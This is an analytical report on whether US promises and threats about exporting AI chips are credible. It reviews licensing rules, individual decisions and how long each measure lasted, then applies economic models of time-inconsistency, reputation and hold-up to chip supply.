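# The Credibility of AI Export Commitments under Case-by-Case Licensing

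## Export promises, export threats and what makes them believable

An AI export commitment is a government's promise or threat about which AI chips and models it will let foreigners buy or use. The commitments with the widest reach come from the United States, whose companies design the leading chips for training and running AI models. The US government has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it also restricted foreign access to two models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Since 2025 the government has relied less on published rules and more on individual licences, private letters and negotiated deals. Foreign buyers often cannot tell from a regulation whether supply will continue next year. They have to judge what American officials will want to do when the time comes, as do smugglers trying to judge whether they will be punished.

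### Licences and the chips that need them

An export licence is official permission to send a specified item to a specified recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is the main licensing office for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and it writes and enforces the controls on them. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers exports from the United States and, as BIS notes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), also shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country.

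According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, an applicant for a licence to export AI chips must attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally limit the licence to the quantity on that order. A data-centre owner who expects to add and replace chips for ten years therefore depends on licences that BIS has not yet issued.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their computing power, which it measures as total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, take its peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The official formula, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

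TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

with the results for all the processing units on the chip added together. MacTOPS stands for trillions of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count such a step as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

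A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled class. A chip that scores between 1,600 and 4,800 is also in that class if its TPP per square millimetre is at least 5.92. For example, a chip that scores 2,400 on 400 square millimetres has a density of 6 and falls in the class, while one with the same score on 500 square millimetres has a density of 4.8 and faces lighter controls. BIS introduced these measures in 2023 after Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built versions for China that stayed just under the previous year's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

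Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the chip's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and to two further country groups. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The rule now applies TPP to data centres as well as chips. An exporter needs a licence for any country if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. A data centre reaches 12 million TPP with 2,500 chips that each score 4,800.

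### From fixed rule to private letter

The TPP threshold is a fixed, published rule, so an engineer can tell from a chip's data sheet whether it needs a licence, without further judgement. BIS officials have discretion over whether to grant the licence, deciding each case on its merits at the time. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless they see a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application separately with no presumed answer.

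Both policies appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a regulation on equipment for supercomputers and chip factories. Buyers in China mostly face a presumption of denial, while buyers headquartered in the United States or in listed partner countries have a presumption of approval. Most other applications are reviewed case by case. The factors officials must consider include "contract sanctity", meaning respect for contracts already signed. This gives some protection to a buyer who has relied on a deal, though officials need only weigh it against the other factors.

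A change in review policy can open a market without changing the threshold. In January 2026 BIS switched some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and an exporter's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An exporter that meets all the conditions gets a review on the merits but is not guaranteed a licence.

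BIS can require a licence for a particular export without publishing a rule about it, by sending the exporter an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Under the supercomputer regulation, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, even orally if a written version follows within two working days. In April 2025 Nvidia and AMD announced new licence requirements for the H20, which Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market, and for equivalent chips. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) infers that BIS imposed the requirements by letter.

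The Commerce Department used the same instrument on 12 June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not offer access only to US citizens, so it switched the models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Letters of this kind can help prevent stockpiling. The Congressional Research Service warns that the slow process of writing a rule can tip off buyers, who then stockpile before it takes effect. Miller & Chevalier think BIS probably chose letters in 2025 to prevent this. But because letters take effect quickly, honest customers get no warning either. HSF Kramer call such requirements volatile and see good reason for businesses abroad to ask whether they should rely on American AI.

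### The promise and the threat

The exporting government makes two commitments. It promises an ally that supply will continue if the ally builds on its chips and guards them, and it threatens to cut off or punish anyone who diverts chips to a forbidden user.

The usual way to cut off a foreign organisation is to put it on the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence to supply it, which BIS usually refuses. The list covers only the organisations it names, so a listed company may be able to restructure around it. The Congressional Research Service notes, for example, that the Chinese company Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020 and that BIS did not list Honor. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates of listed organisations, but it suspended the rule in November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The US can also prosecute and fine exporters that break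 the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million in penalties over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021.

*Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. A threat has to be carried out only if it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept when it works. Once an ally has built its data centre and guarded the chips, Washington must deliver, even if American buyers want the same chips or a trade negotiator would like to hold them back.

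The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sorts the possible aims of AI export policy into controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other countries. A firm promise to supply those products helps promote them, but it gives up the leverage that comes from being able to withhold them.

The promise and the threat also depend on each other. The threat of losing supply deters a data-centre owner only if it expects to keep that supply by behaving well. An owner that expects to lose supply whatever it does gains nothing by guarding its chips.

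### Why sincerity is not enough

A commitment is credible when others expect its maker to carry it out because, when the time comes, doing so will be in the maker's interest or unavoidable. Good intentions at the time of the announcement are not enough. The Monkey Cage's *Thomas Schelling has died* (2016) explains this using the work of Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off in some way. A far-sighted opponent sees that the punisher may later decide not to act, and so ignores the threat.

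Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) made the standard example famous. A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams or levees there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that the government will prefer to protect the houses once they are up. They therefore build on the flood plain, and the government builds the levees.

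Washington may also want to back down from a threat to cut off a chip smuggler's customer. A severe threat is best beforehand, but once the chips have gone, a cut-off would cost American firms sales and might bring retaliation, so leniency looks better. With an ally, Washington is instead tempted to be too harsh. It gains by promising steady supply before the ally builds a data centre. Once the ally has spent its money on one designed for American chips, it cannot easily switch suppliers, and Washington can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up.

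A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents a party from breaking a promise or dropping a threat, or leaves it worse off for doing so. On the flood plain, a law against spending public money on levees would be one if the legislature could not easily repeal it. *Credible Commitments* groups these devices by what they change: the party's freedom of action, its later payoffs, or the risks it runs. A binding rule can be as blunt as "no flood relief, period", in the words of the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, but it can also prescribe different responses to different events, provided that the government fixes them in advance.

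### Who is listening

Allied governments listen to American export promises and threats because they plan whole industries around American decisions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these governments need a consistent position from Washington, especially those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which are part of the chip supply chain. Data-centre investors are concerned more narrowly with whether licences will arrive on time, which goodwill in Washington does not guarantee. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 waited through months of negotiation, and warns that officials lack the capacity for dozens of separate deals and thousands of licensing decisions. Exports could then stop by accident, and for investors the promise would still have failed.

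Chip makers have to choose designs and book factory capacity long before they know what they may sell. A published threshold gives them a target, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just beneath one. The H20 letters showed that designing to a threshold gives little protection. Smugglers care about the chance of being caught and the consequences. They also adapt. The Carnegie Endowment observes that after BIS extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia.

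Beijing looks for signs that a control is open to negotiation. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 BIS withdrew a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. The deal may have been a good one, but allies and smugglers could also see it and draw conclusions about other controls.

### Wise, enforceable or believed

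Arguments about export controls often mix three questions: whether a control is wise, whether the government can enforce it, and whether others believe the government will stand by it. The Chatham House article raises all three. It argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because developers can get more from less hardware by improving their algorithms, which bears on whether the controls are wise. It also reports widespread smuggling, which bears on enforcement, and objects that Washington's policy shifts leave partners unable to plan, which bears on belief. A reader could accept any one of these points and reject the others, since a control can be wise without being credible, or the reverse.

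Credibility concerns only belief, but it is connected to enforcement in one way. A smuggler who is sure of going undetected has no reason to consider what would happen if caught. A threat's credibility therefore depends on what the government would do after finding a violation.

An analyst judging a particular commitment can start with what Washington announced and how long each measure lasted. The analyst can then work out when Washington would gain from breaking the commitment and how easily officials could reverse it, and check that reasoning against earlier supply cut-offs and abandoned threats. Promises to allies and threats to violators need separate judgements, because Washington is tempted to be too harsh in the first case and too lenient in the second. It makes sense to decide how much discretion to keep, and which mechanisms would bind the rest, only after these steps.

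## List what was announced and how long it lasted

Anyone deciding whether to believe Washington's next announcement about chips needs a record of what happened to earlier ones. Each entry should state what officials announced and when, who had to act on it, and when and how it changed. How it changed matters because officials have ended measures by regulation, by press release and by a private assurance to one company, and each method leaves exporters in a different legal position.

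The table below counts each measure's lifetime from the day the government issued it, or told the company concerned, to the day the government replaced it, suspended it or stopped applying it. For measures still in force, the count runs to 5 December 2026.

### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 version applied to companies selling to China. It covered a chip only if both its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links on the models it made for China and kept selling them.

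BIS issued the revision on 17 October 2023, dropping the link test and introducing the TPP and density tests still in use. The revision kept the licence requirement for all of China and took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The first thresholds therefore lasted 406 days. For Nvidia they lasted 381, because on 23 October officials told the company that the new requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips. The published rules do not show this 25-day difference.

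The 2023 thresholds have stood for 1,145 days, longer than any other control in the table, although press reports at the time predicted updates at least once a year. The thresholds determine which chips need a licence, but BIS has since changed how it treats licence applications.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

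The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau, remained barred from buying them. Every other country got a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though approved data-centre operators could buy more. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count against the quota.

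Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS promised a replacement "in the future". The rule had lasted 120 days, and exporters never had to follow most of its requirements in practice.

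The Diffusion Rule remained in legal force much longer. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided on 12 May 2026 that the press release was itself a rule, because it suspended requirements for every exporter, and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress. The Diffusion Rule was therefore still in effect. Exporters could argue that they had relied on the press release, but Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the press release.

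The press release also cast doubt on an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at offices elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered that it did on 31 May 2026, 383 days after the press release, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

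### The H20

None of the H20 decisions was published as a rule. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supply contracts it could no longer use.

On 14 July, 96 days after the first notice, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it licences would be granted. The licence requirement stayed in place. Officials had changed only how they intended to decide applications, and they could change that again without amending any rule.

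Soon after the assurance, President Trump confirmed on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would in return pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Nvidia told investors later that month that it had received some licences but that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment. By then Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s.

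The record needs at least two entries for the H20, one for a restriction that lasted 96 days and one for a payment arrangement with no clear legal form or end date.

### The H200 rule, condition by condition

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the terms down in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026.

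The chip must stay below the ceilings on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth. BIS gives two examples, the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900, so it seems to have set the TPP ceiling just above a product already on the market. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over it. BIS's summary also limits the policy to chips on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would exclude new ones designed to fit under the ceilings, but this condition is not on the list of certifications that applicants must provide.

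BIS applies the 50% cap on sales to China and Macau by comparing the total TPP exported with the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States, from the chip's launch to the application date. For a single model, this is the same as comparing the number of chips, so if Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could export 500,000. As those customers move to newer chips, domestic shipments of the H200 will taper off and the cap will stop rising.

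The supply certification gives American customers priority. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, not just the H200. It must also certify that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. A surge in American demand could therefore halt deliveries to China without any change in policy.

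The buyer has to meet conditions too. It may not be a military user or give one remote access, and it must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter has to list any intended cloud customers linked to China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

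Finally, the independent laboratory that checks each shipment must do its testing in the United States, though it may test a sample. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". An exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory. Officials can therefore interrupt exports without amending the rule or refusing a licence.

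Testing the chips in the United States also lets the government collect a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to enter the country before they go to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter. Unlike the H20 payment, this tariff has a legal basis that exporters can look up.

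### How many chips arrived

Licence decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records on Nvidia and AMD chips for China (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) puts the number of approved applications at 21, but the report is machine-written and so a weak source.

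The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so BIS began approving chips for China a month before it published the January rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

Few chips were delivered for months. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which had set up its own case-by-case import licences. The first deliveries under those licences reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Even then, the two companies had to keep most of the chips that Washington had licensed for them outside mainland China.

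Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

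The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's sales had covered all of them, each chip would have cost $4,000, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters, or it had not yet booked them, or the estimate is too high. In each case, the January rule stayed in force while few chips were supplied, and the known obstacle came from the Chinese government. The record should therefore list how long a rule lasted separately from the quantity of goods supplied under it, along with which government obstructed the supply.

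### A withdrawn draft and the interim rule of November 2026

The replacement that BIS promised in May 2025 was slow to appear. In February 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sent it for review within the government. It withdrew the draft in March without publishing it. The withdrawal broke no promise, because a draft is not a commitment, but it left foreign buyers waiting for a policy.

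BIS released an interim rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. It restricts remote access, in which a customer rents computing power from a distant data centre without taking possession of the chips. BIS had treated remote access as outside its controls since an advisory opinion in January 2009, which it reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule narrows that position but does not abandon it.

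A data centre exceeds the rule's limit of 12 million TPP if about 760 of its H200s serve companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster point out that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster note that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal, so operators who had relied on the 2009 opinion may face questions about past business as well as new limits.

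BIS justifies the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries by citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. The exemption for buyers with American headquarters applies only if the exporter reports monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Under the rule, countries whose governments tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations for organisations there.

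In January 2025, Malaysian data-centre owners faced a quota due to start that May. The quota was removed two days before it was due to start. There were then 555 days in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced neither a quota nor a general licence requirement for Malaysia, followed by a licence requirement without a quota. Owners would also have had trouble working out which office to listen to, since BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

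### The lifetimes

The table adds five measures that need separate treatment: a suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies, the June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models, the Korean chip makers' permissions, the Gulf deals and the 2009 opinion. Dates for the affiliates rule come from the Federal Register (2025). A plus sign marks a measure still in force on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Who had to act on it | Start | What changed, and how | Life in days |
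|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion that remote computing is not an export | Cloud and data-centre companies | January 2009 | BIS narrowed it by interim rule, 19 November 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| First chip thresholds | Sellers to China | 7 October 2022 | BIS replaced them with a stricter rule, 17 November 2023 | 406 |
| Open-ended permission to equip Korean-owned chip factories in China | Samsung and SK Hynix | October 2023 | BIS ended it on 31 December 2025 and moved to annual licences | About 800 |
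| Revised chip thresholds | Chip designers and exporters | 17 October 2023 | No change to the main thresholds | 1,145+ |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters and buyers worldwide | 13 January 2025 | BIS stopped enforcement by press release, 13 May 2025, and removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026 | 120 (675 until removal) |
| H20 licence demand | Nvidia | 9 April 2025 | Officials privately assured Nvidia of licences, made public on 14 July 2025 | 96 |
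| Gulf chip deals | Emirati and Saudi buyers | May 2025 | No announced end; supply depends on individual licences | Open |
| 15% revenue share | Nvidia and AMD | 11 August 2025 | No clear end date | Unclear |
| Affiliates rule | Exporters to companies owned by listed organisations | 30 September 2025 | BIS suspended it, 10 November 2025 | 41 |
| H200 review policy | Sellers to China | 13 January 2026 | No change | 326+ |
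| Worldwide licensing draft | Nobody yet | February 2026 | Commerce withdrew it in March 2026 | Under 60, never in force |
| Letter on Anthropic's models | Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | Commerce lifted the controls, 30 June 2026 | 18 |
| Interim rule on remote access and five countries | Exporters and data-centre owners | 16 November 2026 | No change | 19+ |

Most of the short-lived measures are recent. Six of the measures issued since January 2025 were rules or formal demands with clear dates. The interim rule of November 2026 is too new to judge. Of the other five, only the H200 policy lasted more than 120 days.

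All four short-lived measures were restrictions, and the government relaxed its position each time. The three older positions that ended (the first thresholds, the Korean permission and the opinion on remote computing) lasted much longer, and the government replaced them with tighter policy. This fits the two temptations in the previous section, to be lenient with violators and harsh with partners who have already invested. But it is weak evidence for them, partly because the H20 demand and the Diffusion Rule were not punishments for a violation.

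The sample is also very small. If each new measure had an even chance of lasting beyond 120 days, at least four out of five would still fail to do so nearly one time in five (6/32). The measures are not independent either, since several of the changes came out of the same negotiations with Beijing. Leaving out the measures still in force would make the average life look too short, because the longest-lived would drop out.

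A measure that ends early is also not always a broken commitment. The 2023 revision closed a gap that Nvidia was using, so keeping the first thresholds longer would have preserved the policy's wording but undermined its purpose. A new administration ended the Diffusion Rule early, amid protests against it from industry and allied governments, many of which welcomed its end. The officials who reversed course on the H20, the affiliates rule and the Anthropic letter dropped measures that their own administration had issued a few weeks or months before, which is stronger evidence that a measure will not last.

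Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards tighter control since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That is true of who the controls cover. They began with chips sent to China, spread to Chinese companies' offices abroad and now cover data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. But the limit on what China may buy has loosened. BIS will now consider applications for chips with more than four times the 4,800 TPP threshold for the strictest controls. The same four years could therefore look like tightening to a foreign data-centre owner and loosening to a Chinese buyer.

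The table is missing some measures because outsiders learn of an is-informed letter only if the recipient discloses it. Nvidia has to disclose important letters to its shareholders, but a privately owned company may say nothing. The table could therefore undercount both short-lived measures and undisclosed letters that have stayed in force for years.

The next entry may come from Congress. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that such curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the measures needed to go into the bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed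 by Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. As of 5 December the bill had not become law. If it does, the statute will set a minimum of about 550 days for the ban, longer than the first chip thresholds lasted.

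## Work out when breaking the commitment pays

The lifetimes in the table show how often Washington has changed course, but the record is too short for an ally to judge from it whether the next promise will last. The ally also needs to work out what officials would gain and lose by breaking the promise once its data centre is built. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for inflation and taxes, and their method also works for chips.

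### Why well-meaning officials break good promises

Kydland and Prescott, who used the flood plain as an example, set the problem out over two periods. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S, that depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly according to the policy they expect in period 2. By then x₁ is in the past, so a government with discretion takes it as given and chooses the π₂ that satisfies

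∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

Here ∂ marks the effect of a small change, and X₂ describes how people's period-2 decisions respond to policy. A small change in policy affects welfare through those decisions and also directly, and at the best choice the two effects cancel out. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

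The extra term is the effect of expected policy on people's decisions in period 1, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. For a chip supplier, x₁ is the ally's data centre and π₂ is the terms of supply after the ally has built it. Officials who set supply terms at that point ignore this effect, because the data centre already exists. Ignoring it does no harm only if expected policy does not influence the earlier decisions, or if those decisions do not affect welfare.

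In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government wants what the public wants, understands the economy and considers the whole future, but it still does worse with discretion than with a rule. This is because nothing makes tomorrow's officials consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do today. Kydland and Prescott stress that the reason is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil".

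Patents create the same temptation. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, notes that a government with pure discretion would cancel all old patents "once and for all" and keep issuing new ones, though inventors would not trust them. Kydland and Prescott's oil example is closer to chips. In the 1970s some people wanted to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits. They argued correctly that this could not change past investments, but companies that expect such taxes drill fewer wells.

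Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that repeatedly measured how firms invest and then reset a tax credit to match. Each reset changed how firms invested, which made the measurements out of date. In one run, the first two resets helped, but the final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, the swings kept growing. Nvidia's redesigned chips made the 2022 thresholds out of date in much the same way.

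To fix this, they proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a slow process for changing the rules except in emergencies. One suggestion was that new rules should take effect only after two years, whereas the interim rule of November 2026 took effect after three days.

### Reputation in place of a rule

Governments keep many promises that no law forces them to keep. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain this by letting the government and the public meet again and again. In each period the government's cost is

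(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is now inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. Inflation does harm, but surprise inflation brings a benefit, such as lower unemployment.

If a and b are both 1, a government with discretion chooses inflation of 1. People expect this, so there is no surprise and the government's loss is 0.5. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the loss is 0. If people expect zero and the government inflates anyway, its loss is −0.5, so the temptation to cheat is 0.5. Suppose that after cheating the government loses the public's trust for one period and bears the 0.5 loss from discretion in that period. Because this penalty comes later, the government multiplies it by a discount factor, q, the value today of one unit next period. Since q is below 1, the penalty is smaller than the temptation, and reputation alone cannot enforce zero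 inflation.

It can enforce a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate that the government has no reason to exceed is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). This is about 5% of the rate under discretion when q is 0.9, and a third of it when q is 0.5. A government that cares little about the future can credibly promise only a small improvement.

Barro and Gordon also show that reputation deters cheating only if a government cannot restore it immediately, since cheating would otherwise go unpunished. Longer punishments deter more. But they cannot satisfactorily predict how long a punishment will last, because many patterns of expectation can sustain themselves, including one in which nobody ever trusts the government. Barro calls reputation an uncertain approximation to an enforced rule. He observes that governments rely on it in many areas, possibly because formal rules cost too much to set up and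 enforce.

### A supply promise in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a promise to supply chips. The numbers here are invented, and an analyst would replace them with estimates for a real deal.

An ally is deciding whether to spend 60, which it cannot recover, on a data centre designed for American chips. After paying for chips, it will get 100 from the data centre if American supply continues, and 30 if it has to switch to another supplier. Washington gains 20 if it keeps its promise, because the ally guards the chips and keeps Chinese equipment out.

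Once the ally has built, it would give up as much as 70 to keep its American supply, since switching would reduce the data centre's value from 100 to 30. Washington could take the 70 as a payment, a tariff concession or a diplomatic favour. An ally forced to give up this much stops cooperating, so Washington gets the 70 instead of the 20 from cooperation.

| What happens | Ally | Washington |
|---|---|---|
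| The ally does not build | 0 | 0 |
| The ally builds and Washington keeps the promise | 40 | 20 |
| The ally builds and Washington breaks the promise | −30 | 70 |

If Washington and the ally play only once, Washington would break its promise, because breaking it earns 70 and keeping it earns 20. The ally foresees this and does not build, so both get nothing. If Washington could not break the promise, the ally would build and Washington would earn 20.

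In practice the ally does not know who will be in office or how much they will want a concession. If it puts the probability that the promise will hold at p, it should build when

40p − 30(1 − p) ≥ 0, which means p ≥ 3/7, or about 43%.

An ally can therefore have good reason to build even if it thinks Washington will probably break the promise, so a large investment in American chips is not good evidence that the investor trusts Washington.

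McLaren (1994), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, studies hold-up between countries. Marjorie Bowker, a retired Canadian judge, campaigned in 1988 against a free-trade agreement that either side could cancel on six months' notice. She argued that once Canadian factories had invested to serve the American market, the United States could extract concessions by threatening to cancel. In McLaren's model, workers in a small country must choose an industry before it negotiates with a large one. Because they expect a deal, so many choose export industries that their government cannot refuse bad terms. The small country can end up worse off than it would have been if everyone had expected a trade war and got one, or if it had not traded at all. It gains from the expected negotiations only if the two economies differ enough and consumers can readily substitute one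 good for another.

McLaren concedes that such sunk costs are hard to measure. But the model shows a risk that the supply game leaves out because it treats the ally as a single decision-maker. Private investors who each consider only their own returns can together weaken their country's bargaining position.

### When the game repeats

Now suppose the ally decides every round whether to build another data centre, and never builds again if Washington breaks a promise. By keeping its promises Washington earns 20 a round. With a discount factor of δ, that stream is worth

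20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20/(1 − δ).

Breaking the promise earns 70 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping it earns 20 per round, which is worth 20/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as breaking it if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. More generally, δ must be at least one minus the ratio of the gain per round from keeping the promise to the one-time gain from breaking it.

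The result is sensitive to the figures. If Washington could pressure the ally and still get its cooperation for that round, breaking the commitment would earn 90 and the threshold would rise to 7/9, or about 0.78.

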